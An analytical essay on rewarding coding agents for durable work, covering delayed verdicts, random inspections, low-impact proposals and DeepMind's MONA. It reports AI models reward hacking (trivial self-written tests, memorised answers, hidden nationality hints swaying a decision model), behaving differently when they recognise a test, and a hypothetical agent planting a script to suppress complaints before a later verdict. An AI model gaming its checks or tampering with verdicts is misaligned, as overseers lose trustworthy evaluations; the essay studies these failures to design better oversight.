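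Zeng and colleagues use the rewards to evaluate models, not to train them. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. A developer training on long chains would therefore see few complete successes, although the rewards for individual steps would still help.

Training on chains has already begun in the form of imitation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how an agent worked through real changes to a project in their original order, keeping its own code from one change to the next. Its developers joined the results from 10,175 projects into long training examples. A model can learn from such examples how to continue its own work, but imitating them does not reward it for early decisions that make later work easier.

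*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) changes the reward, but still assigns it at handover. An AI judge inspects several patches that pass the tests for the same task, runs further checks and ranks them by quality, including how easy they would be to maintain. The reward therefore depends on how well the judge predicts which code will cause trouble later. A developer could test those predictions by having agents make the later changes. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents make such changes in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* and found that their success rates fell by up to 13.1% on agent-written code.

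Rewarding real later success would require many more runs. A developer could separate the quality of the code from the difficulty of the next task by collecting eight versions of the first change and giving agents the same next task starting from each version. Eight attempts from each version would require 64 runs. Steps in *Multi-step SWE* have time limits of two to four hours, so 64 full-length runs would take 128 to 256 hours for a single first change. Even then, each version's estimated success rate would have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points.

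Each later reward also has to be hard to cheat. While building their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that a program could appear to run an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its answers to repeated inputs, while their own reference solution was only 38 times faster. They now change the inputs on every timed run. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for the whole chain could have carried its stored answers from one step to the next.

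## What repeated checks change

Developers can check an agent's work more than once by running the same tests repeatedly as it works, by adding new tests at each stage and keeping the old ones, or by checking at times the agent cannot predict. For the shop, that would mean running the six order dates on every draft, adding dates whenever the shop asks for a new feature, or testing the delivery dates on randomly chosen Fridays. These arrangements are easy to confuse, but they give the agent quite different reasons to write code that lasts.

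### The same tests, again and again

In *SpecBench*, visible tests check single features and held-out tests combine them. A search program repeatedly picked a draft, had the agent revise it and ran the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether more rounds of revision would turn brittle drafts into sound programs. If so, the gap between visible and held-out scores should have shrunk as the search went on.

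The gap, measured at every step, did not reliably shrink in either typical runs (the average of the middle half) or the worst ones (the 90th percentile). The typical gap stayed above zero throughout for all three agents. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search, while Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps that grew in later steps. In the worst runs, the gaps persisted to the end and grew in several settings.

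The search method made some difference. The typical gap rose late in the search under AIDE, which explores several branches, and under Linear, which keeps revising a single draft. It stayed flatter under Autoresearch, which also revises a single draft but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. But Codex had its largest overall gap under Autoresearch, so keeping the best-scoring draft does not eliminate the gap.

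A program can get better for the user even as the gap between its visible and held-out scores widens. If a draft passes 60% of the visible tests and 50% of the held-out ones, and a later version passes 95% and 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25. The experiment shows that the visible score can become a poorer guide to the program's quality as the search goes on. It used models from early 2026, and newer ones vary widely in how often they reward hack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

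Repetition helps so little because it adds pressure without adding information. A thousand runs of the shop's six order dates reveal nothing about a seventh date, or about January. But every new draft is another chance for a shortcut to turn up and win. Suppose honest drafts of a large program pass at most 95% of the visible tests, and one draft in fifty is a shortcut that passes them all. If the search keeps the draft with the highest score, the chance that it ends up with a shortcut after n drafts is

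1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 2% after one draft, 18% after ten, 64% after fifty and 87% after a hundred, even though the agent is no more likely to cheat on the last draft than on the first.

The shop could draw six new order dates for every run. A lookup table would then fail on the next run, and each run would add some information. The one-year rule would still pass every time if all the dates came from 2026.

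### New tests on top of the old ones

Keeping old tests stops an agent from meeting a new requirement by abandoning an earlier one. Suppose the shop adds tests with order dates from 2027, and each test sets the computer's clock to its own year. If the shop dropped the 2026 tests, an agent that had written the one-year rule could pass by changing its weekend dates from 3 and 4 January to 2 and 3 January. If the shop kept them, that change would make them fail, so the code would have to handle both weekends. Each new year would add another branch that later changes must leave intact.

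As with the two-year rule, adding another year can still be easier than writing the full rule. An early shortcut becomes expensive sooner if a new requirement rules out simply adding to it. Suppose the shop next asks the function to accept an order for any future year. The full rule needs a small change, which takes off 2 points. The one-year rule has to go, and writing the full rule in its place takes off 10. If each stage pays 20 points, the totals are

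durable start: (20 − 10) + (20 − 2) = 28

fragile start: (20 − 4) + (20 − 10) = 26

The durable start wins by 2 points if training credits all of the second stage's points to the agent's first-stage choice. If training credits only a share w of those points, the durable start totals 10 + 18w and the other start totals 16 + 10w, so the durable start wins only when w is above 0.75. When w is 0, the scores are 10 and 16, the same as if only the first stage were graded.

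A developer can set w to 0 without meaning to. If each stage is a separate episode, the reward for the first stage depends only on that stage's tests, and any extra work its code causes later lowers the next attempt's score instead. That lower score may not be useful for training either, because some methods compare attempts that all start from the same code. Bad inherited code tends to lower all their scores together, so much of its effect cancels out when they are compared.

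In *SlopCodeBench*, old tests still count at each checkpoint, but the agent starts every session with no memory of the last. This is a reasonable way to evaluate an agent, but if a developer trained on it and rewarded each checkpoint separately, the agent would treat each one as a separate deadline and learn to pass the current one. A total score over all the rounds, such as the one in *SWE-CI*, could reward early decisions for their later effects if training applied the score to those decisions.

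### A last check that the agent can see coming

Even with full credit, no stage comes after the last one to expose its shortcuts. Whether this also undermines the earlier stages depends on what the earlier checks can penalize.

Suppose the shop's agent maintains the delivery code and makes one change a week. A careful change takes 6 points more effort than a shortcut. A shortcut still works on that week's Friday but fails by the following Friday. The shop checks the code on four Fridays and takes away 20 points for each shortcut that has failed. In weeks 1 to 3, a shortcut saves 6 points and loses 20 a week later, so the agent is careful. In week 4, a shortcut saves 6 points and the last check happens before it fails, so the agent takes the shortcut.

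A shortcut in week 3 loses 20 points on the fourth Friday whatever the agent does in week 4. So even if the agent will cut corners in week 4, week 3 does not effectively become the last week that matters, and the same reasoning does not extend back to week 2 and earlier.

If the only penalty is a loss of trust, the argument does extend back to the first week. Suppose the shop cannot deduct points. Instead, it pays a bonus in advance to an agent it expects to be careful, and stops paying after a failure. It expects a shortcut in week 4, so it pays no bonus that week. The agent then has no bonus to lose by cutting corners in week 3. The shop can foresee this, so it pays no bonus in week 3 either, and the same reasoning applies to weeks 2 and 1. A developer who can deduct points for each failure avoids this problem.

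Now suppose the shop decides at random, after each Friday's check, whether to check again a week later. If the chance is always 75%, the average number of checks is still four, because 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4. But the agent never knows whether a week is the last. Taking a shortcut in any week loses it 0.75 × 20 = 15 points on average, so it always does better to be careful. This holds as long as the chance of another check stays above 30%.

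Slower failures are harder to deter under either plan. If a shortcut takes k weeks to fail, the random checks have to continue for k more weeks to catch it, and the expected loss is 20 × 0.75ᵏ. The agent is careful when this loss is more than 6.

| Weeks until a shortcut fails | Four fixed checks: when the agent is careful | 75% chance of another check: expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weeks 1 to 3 | 15.0 |
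| 2 | weeks 1 and 2 | 11.3 |
| 3 | week 1 | 8.4 |
| 4 | never | 6.3 |
| 5 | never | 4.7 |

Both plans average the same number of checks, but the random plan deters every shortcut that fails within four weeks, while the fixed plan can't deter all of them in its last weeks. Neither would deter a one-year rule written for Friday 9 October, which would pass every weekly check until 8 January, 13 weeks later. Deterring that rule with 20 points at stake would require at least a 91% chance of a further check, which means more than eleven checks on average.

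A single surprise check on one of the next ten Fridays does not have the same effect as repeated checks. After the check, the agent knows there won't be another, and if nine Fridays pass without one, it knows the check will come on the tenth.

### When surprise is worth having

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) work out when an inspector should prefer random visits to regular ones. They consider a firm that privately chooses how much effort to put into quality at every moment. Its quality is either high or low and can switch at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm's income depends on its reputation. If the firm knows the dates of the visits, it may do what they call "window dressing", working hard shortly before a visit and relaxing straight after it.

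They prove that the firm will keep up full effort only if, at every moment between visits,

average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q

T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts later income, and λ is the rate at which the effect of today's effort wears off. The threshold q is the cost of effort divided by what that effort would earn the firm if the public could always see the firm's quality.

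Suppose r + λ is 0.1 a week and q is 0.5. With regular visits, effort is hardest to sustain just after a visit, when the next is furthest away. Visits can therefore be at most 6.9 weeks apart, the time T at which e^(−0.1T) falls to 0.5. If visits come at random at a constant rate of m a week, the average of e^(−0.1T) over the wait T until the next visit is m / (m + 0.1). This equals 0.5 when m is 0.1, or one visit every ten weeks on average. Random inspection therefore sustains the same effort with about 5 visits a year instead of 7.5.

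Visits at regular intervals give the firm just enough reason to work on the day after a visit and more than enough on the day before the next, so some of the incentive is wasted. Random visits at a constant rate keep the incentive steady, and Varas and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest policy for an inspector who only wants to keep the firm working.

An inspector may also want the information for its own sake, for instance to ground an unsafe aircraft. A random schedule sometimes sends the inspector back the day after a visit, when there is little new to learn. Regular visits are therefore better for gathering information, especially if the firm would take care anyway. When both purposes matter, the best policy can be to leave each firm alone for a fixed time after a visit, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

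In this model, regular inspections are best if information has value in itself and each inspection takes few enough resources. An automatic test of the shop's delivery dates takes almost no time, so the shop could run it every night and would gain little from making the checks random. Random checks are more useful when each one needs a person, such as a maintainer who reads the code.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) studies a worker on a long project whose employer fires him if an inspection finds him shirking. Random inspections are best if his work mainly delays breakdowns, and periodic ones are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. By that test, an agent maintaining delivery code calls for random checks, while one searching for a new proof might call for periodic ones.

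Both models describe someone who keeps working between checks, so they are a better fit for an agent that maintains code than for one that hands it over and never sees it again. The agent that hands over its code makes its choice once and can't reduce its effort between checks, but keeping the check date secret still stops it from writing a rule that lasts only until then.

### Hospitals in inspection week

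Random inspections can improve behaviour in practice. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which injury rates fell by 9.4% at companies that received random safety inspections, compared with companies that received none. But a lasting improvement after an inspection is different from steady effort by people who expect one, and American hospitals provide some evidence about that kind of effort.

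The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can face penalties, lose its accreditation or close. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used about 1.7 million admissions of patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

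Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting drops. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% otherwise, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74).

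The patients were similar in both periods, and the hospitals did not admit significantly fewer. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while the inspectors were there. If so, the chance of a surprise inspection had not kept them as careful in other weeks. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that maintaining inspection-week vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths at large teaching hospitals.

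That estimate assumes people can keep up an emergency effort for a year. The cause of the drop is also uncertain. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's account of the study for Harvard Medical School, reports that the benefit disappeared soon after the visits and did not seem to come from the things inspectors look at. Infection rates, for example, did not change. Barnett and colleagues suggest that being watched made staff more attentive in general.

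The study also does not show that unannounced visits have no effect on work between visits. All the hospitals were subject to them, so nobody observed how staff would have worked without the threat of a visit. The chance of a visit was also far from constant, because a hospital that has just had one can expect at least 18 months without another. With the figures in the earlier example, a visit 78 weeks away would contribute e^(−7.8), or about 0.0004, towards a threshold of 0.5, so the theory would predict little extra effort in the weeks just after a visit.

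### Checks that the agent recognises

The hospital inspections were unannounced, but once they began, everyone could see the inspectors. A check that people do not notice can give a different result. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect* compared open and hidden observation of hand washing by health workers. How often staff followed the rules differed by 24 percentage points between the two, within the range of 7 to 34 points found in earlier work.

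AI models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that outputs from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than those from any other recent Claude model. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to one coding environment that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the result very tentative.

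Agents that recognise a test do not always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. The models voiced suspicion of a test far more often in a test than in roughly comparable real work, yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed the test's purpose correctly and 22.8% of the time when it guessed the opposite purpose. An agent's care or carelessness during a recognisable check may not carry over to the shop's ordinary work.

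Finished code is less of a problem, because it can't change its behaviour when a check begins unless the agent has written it to detect one. The agent's ability to recognise a check matters while it is still writing or maintaining the code. Developers can make checks harder to recognise by building them from ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in a simulated deployment as in real use. More simply, the shop can pick a few real orders at random each week and compare the dates it promised with a calendar, so that the agent never receives a separate test to recognise.

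## Agents that are meant not to care what happens after the deadline

Making the shop's agent's points depend on a check in January gives it a reason to write code that lasts. Some safety proposals instead set a deadline so that an agent has nothing to gain from later events. These two aims hardly conflict for a date function, since an agent that wants correct delivery dates next year can do little harm, but they do conflict when an agent could get a good verdict in ways its developers would not want and might never notice.

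### How a later verdict creates a stake

Let T be the deadline and D the delay before the verdict. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent tends to do whatever brings it more reward.
2. If the shop settles the reward at T, later events cannot change it, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them.
3. If the shop settles the reward at T + D, events between the two dates can change it.
4. What the agent does before T can affect those events.
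5. The agent therefore has a reason to bring about whatever leads to a good verdict. Working code is one way. Customers who don't complain and a reviewer who looks only at easy orders are others.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use a formal version of this reasoning. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, they draw arrows from causes to effects and look for chains that start at the agent's action and end at its reward. With a check on Friday, the chain is short:

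code → Friday's test results → reward

With a verdict in January, it is longer:

code → everything that affects the verdict until January → verdict → reward

The agent now has an incentive to control every link, including the verdict itself.

Taking away the agent's access on Friday removes only part of this incentive. The agent can no longer keep repairing the code until the verdict, the way the American training centres looked after their trainees for three months. But step 4 concerns what the agent does before T, when it could still schedule a script to run in January, after the agent has stopped, and replace wrong dates with blanks. The sealed-room proposal would lose its protection if the verdict came a month after the operator opened the door, even if the operator switched the agent off when leaving.

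Step 1 can also fail. An agent trained on January verdicts may have learned to write general code, and would write it even for a customer who never checked. It would then not care what happens in January. Training would still favour whatever had earned good verdicts, so if blank dates led to fewer complaints, they would become more common, but as a habit rather than a plan to influence the verdict. Conversely, an agent whose rewards are settled on Friday may still care about January. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" of its own may pursue reward hacks that its training never directly encouraged.

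A short delay and a narrow check give the agent a smaller stake in what happens after the deadline. Suppose the agent can guarantee a good verdict on the fragile version by interfering, which takes k points of effort. With the shop's usual figures, the durable version earns 10 points and the fragile one 20 − 4 − k, so the agent does better by interfering if k is below 6. Raising the reward does not help, because interference secures the larger reward too, so the shop has to make interference harder. It could copy Friday's code to a computer that the agent cannot reach, run four weeks of real orders through the code, and compare the dates with a calendar. The agent could then influence the verdict only through the code and the orders.

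But a check like that misses much of what makes code durable. Four weeks from early October is too short to expose the one-year rule, and correct dates do not show how hard the code will be to change. A broader, later check would cover more of this, but its result would also depend on more events that the agent might influence.

### Bounded tasks and low impact

A deadline is one of the limits safety researchers have proposed for an agent's goals. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the aim as an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

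Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains why such an agent needs more than a time limit. In its example, a broomstick has to fill a cauldron before 1pm, but it can never be certain that the cauldron is full because its cameras might be faulty. If it maximizes the probability of success, it will keep adding water and flood the workshop before the deadline. The entry suggests letting it accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron to 90%. It then has no reason to keep adding water, though a plan that floods the workshop would still be acceptable.

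In the discussion below Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one contributor would have people work out which short-term goals will lead to good long-term results, and have the AI carry out those goals. Another objects that people would then have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. For the shop, this arrangement means somebody must think of the new year on Friday and include it in the request.

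Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes a further limit, low impact, which would make an AI not want to carry out larger-scale plans. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to define it. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's ordinary goal, which has an upper limit. R is a penalty for the agent's impact on the world, which has no upper limit, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty compares the world in which someone switches the AI on with one in which the signal to switch it on fails. One version of R takes millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange, and measures the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of them. Another version measures how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps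 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever run.

Such an agent does care what happens after it stops. Its penalty depends on its own forecast of the later world, so unlike the broomstick, it has a motive not to wreck the world at 2pm. It calculates the penalty before it acts, so nobody has to wait to grade it.

The penalty also discourages useful effects, such as the correct delivery dates a shop wants in January. Armstrong and Levinstein consider lowering μ gradually until the agent does something useful, but warn that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

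They also suggest an exemption for effects the owners want. For example, the owners of an AI that gives stock market advice announce that the advice was good if they are ten times richer after a year. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, one with the AI and one in which a random message happened to be just as good. The owners' wealth does not count as impact, but anything else unusual that the AI did still would.

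The announcement is a later verdict, but the agent gets no reward for it. Armstrong and Levinstein add in a footnote that telling the AI to make the announcement happen "would be very dangerous", because the announcement is only loosely connected with what the owners really want. A shop that rewards its agent for a good verdict in January gives it much the same instruction. The exemption avoids this because it only keeps the penalty from applying to success. The agent's reason to succeed still has to come from u, and if u depends on next year's results, the agent again has a stake in them.

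Even without an exemption, nobody has a ready-to-use definition of low impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) call the formal definition elusive in *Low-impact agency*, their review of these proposals.

### Counting January on Friday

The shop could avoid waiting by basing part of Friday's reward on a forecast. Suppose a reviewer estimates that the full rule has a 90% chance of still working in a year and the one-year rule has a 20% chance. The shop gives the usual 20 points for passing the tests, plus 10 points times her estimate. The expected scores are then 10 + 9 = 19 for the durable version and 16 + 2 = 18 for the fragile one.

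What happens in January no longer affects the agent's points, but the agent has a reason to impress the reviewer, for example by writing confident comments in the code. The shop can make this harder by testing the reviewer's forecasts on other programmers' old code, since it already knows what happened to that code.

Grading the agent on a very accurate forecast of January's verdict would give it a stake in that verdict again. If the reviewer could foresee that a hidden script would suppress complaints and so lead to a good verdict, and she rewarded the agent for that verdict, the agent would gain from leaving the script in place, just as it would if she had waited until January. She avoids this by judging whether the code is good instead of predicting the verdict.

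Researchers who study side effects have proposed more exact ways to account for later consequences in advance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If the shortest route takes N steps, the reachability is γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1. Relative reachability penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Because some damage takes time to appear, the comparison can use inaction rollouts, which simulate the world forward from both the actual state and the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in either. A long enough rollout of the one-year rule would include the Saturday deliveries in January.

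Suppose a programmer later wants to add Saturday deliveries. That takes one step if the shop has the full rule, five if it has the one-year rule, and ten if it has no date function. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.35. An agent that replaced an existing full rule with the one-year rule would get a penalty of 0.90 − 0.59 = 0.31. But if the shop had no date function before, either rule makes the change easier, so the agent gets no penalty for writing either one. This kind of measure can protect good code from damage, but it gives an agent no reason to write good code.

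*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) does provide such a reason, by rewarding the agent for leaving future tasks possible. *Be Considerate* (2021) sets out the simplest form of this reward. Let F(i) be the probability that task i comes up and Vᵢ(s) the value of starting it from state s, which is γᴺ if its goal is N steps away. With β setting the size of the credit, the agent receives

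β(1 − γ) × Σ F(i)Vᵢ(s) after an ordinary step, and

β × Σ F(i)Vᵢ(s) at the end of the episode.

The last reward is larger because it replaces all the rewards that would have followed. An agent that stayed in the same state forever would receive the smaller reward at every step, discounted by another factor of γ each time. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1 / (1 − γ), those rewards add up to exactly the larger one. The agent receives all its reward for the future at the deadline, so nothing that happens afterwards can change it.

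Say the shop sets β at 30 and considers two future tasks equally likely: adding Saturday deliveries and accepting orders for later years. Each takes one step with the full rule, so the credit is 30 × 0.9 = 27. With the one-year rule they take five and six steps, so the credit is 30 × (0.59 + 0.53) / 2 = 16.8. Adding the original payoffs gives 37 for the durable version and 32.8 for the fragile one.

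The agent can still tailor its code to the tasks on the list. It gets no credit for making public holidays easy to add if that task is not on the list. The formula also assumes someone will take the shortest route, which a real programmer may not find. And somebody has to estimate the values on Friday, with the same risk of error as any other forecast.

Credit for future tasks can also give an agent a bad incentive to stop other people from doing things that would make those tasks impossible. For instance, it might lock a file that a programmer wants to delete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* reports that its full method does not introduce such "interference" incentives, but it leaves the extension to settings that involve chance for later work.

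### Approving one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

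Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an agent that wrote its own tests. They trained the agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 649 short Python problems and evaluated it on another 500. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the problem. In the second step, the agent wrote the solution, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the solution, and long solutions incurred a penalty. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent in its instructions that it was a bad programmer.

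The researchers trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten with MONA, on the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were reward hacking heavily. When asked to sort a list, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a "solution" that returned its input unchanged. An agent trained with MONA sorted the list. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the training reward but lower on held-out tests.

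A small calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both get full marks for correctness, worth 0.1. The agent's solution then passes 80% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the credit for the first step is:

| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

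MONA removes the advantage of trivial tests, but it does not reward thorough ones. Its agents probably wrote varied tests because the model already tended to. MONA can also change what an agent tends to do if the approval score favours the right behaviour. In a grid game called Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated and used MONA to train it to stop.

In that game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking a camera with another box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that after ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases. After training with MONA and ideal approval, it never cheated and did what was intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting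 agents never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned the game yet.

MONA would not by itself stop the shop's agent from handing in fragile code. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, even with MONA, an agent in their programming experiment could store the expected answers in the second step. The shop's lookup table is the same trick, and the agent can write it without earlier preparation. The one-year rule also takes only one step if the agent writes the whole function at once. The overseer has to recognise fragile code or divide the job into steps small enough to judge.

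The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder and that an overseer would have had no reason to approve. In early 2025, they proposed MONA for far more capable future systems, whose reward hacking people might fail to detect. They did not recommend it for the systems available then.

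### Leaving the upkeep to someone else

The shop could also split the work between two agents. One writes the function and finishes on Friday. The other keeps it running, with a new task and a new check every week. Neither agent's score depends on what happens after its own deadline.

This does not remove the reason to write fragile code, because the first agent still gets 16 points for the one-year rule and 10 for the full one. The upkeep agent also has a reason to take shortcuts. If a patch that lasts a week takes 1 point of effort and a proper rewrite takes 10, the agent will patch the function every week. After a year the patches have taken 52 points of effort, and the shop still has no full rule. Somebody at the shop has to notice this and order the rewrite as a separate task.

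Penalising the first agent for the upkeep would reward it for writing durable code, but would also give it a stake in what the other agent does. Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows what such a stake can lead to. An agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

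The researchers then changed how they scored the summaries under MONA, giving each one to a separate model that was no longer being trained and using the result of that model's decision as the approval. The hints came back because the agent learned how to sway the separate model, even though that model could not learn to cooperate. A builder rewarded according to an upkeep agent's results could similarly learn what makes that agent report that all is well.

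Armstrong and Levinstein describe a way to stop two agents from planning around each other. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at an asteroid. Each works out one of the two coordinates and cares only about worlds in which the other was never switched on. In those worlds the laser misses, so each can give its coordinate and still count as having low impact. When both coordinates are given, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is active. An upkeep agent has to read the builder's code, so only the builder could work under the assumption that the other agent was never switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that several low-impact AIs may together have a large impact.

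### Is it still short-sighted if the grader has seen the results?

Suppose the shop's reviewer waits until January, sees how the code turned out, and gives a separate mark to each decision the agent made on Friday. Training credits each decision only with its own mark. Researchers disagree about whether this is still short-sighted training.

Supporters of agents that disregard what happens after the deadline argue that, during training, such an agent never has to accept a low mark now to earn a higher one later, and the reviewer can mark down a decision that led to a good result by bad means. They also argue that people are better at judging actions than at writing rewards. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles because that earned points, which a person judging each turn would not have approved.

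Critics answer that the reviewer now does the agent's planning. If several decisions together give her a false but pleasing picture of January, she will rate them all highly, and training will reinforce the whole plan much as a single reward in January would have. A careful reviewer might notice the trick, but she could have noticed it under ordinary training too.

The loan experiment supports the critics. Each summary got credit only for its own score, but that score depended on what happened next, and the hidden plan returned. Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer's prediction of whether a step would help her finish the job herself. Approval based on simulating the outcome with the agent's own later actions ranks near the bottom. Approval calculated from the real outcome ranks last, because it makes the method equivalent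 to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ignoring outcomes also makes some actions harder to judge. An overseer may not know whether an email was a good idea until the reply arrives, so if she must judge it at once, she has to guess. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots gave much better shopping advice when the ratings came after a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues regard misleading advice as a single-step problem, and would rather improve the overseer's judgment than show her the outcome.

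The two experiments differ in what the agent could influence. In the shopping task, the outcome depended on whether a television had 8K resolution, which the chatbot could not change. In the loan task, it depended on a decision-maker whom the agent's summary could sway. The shop's verdict in January could resemble either one. It might depend on which days of January 2027 fall on a weekend, which the agent cannot change, or on how many customers complain, which can be affected by what the agent writes on Friday.
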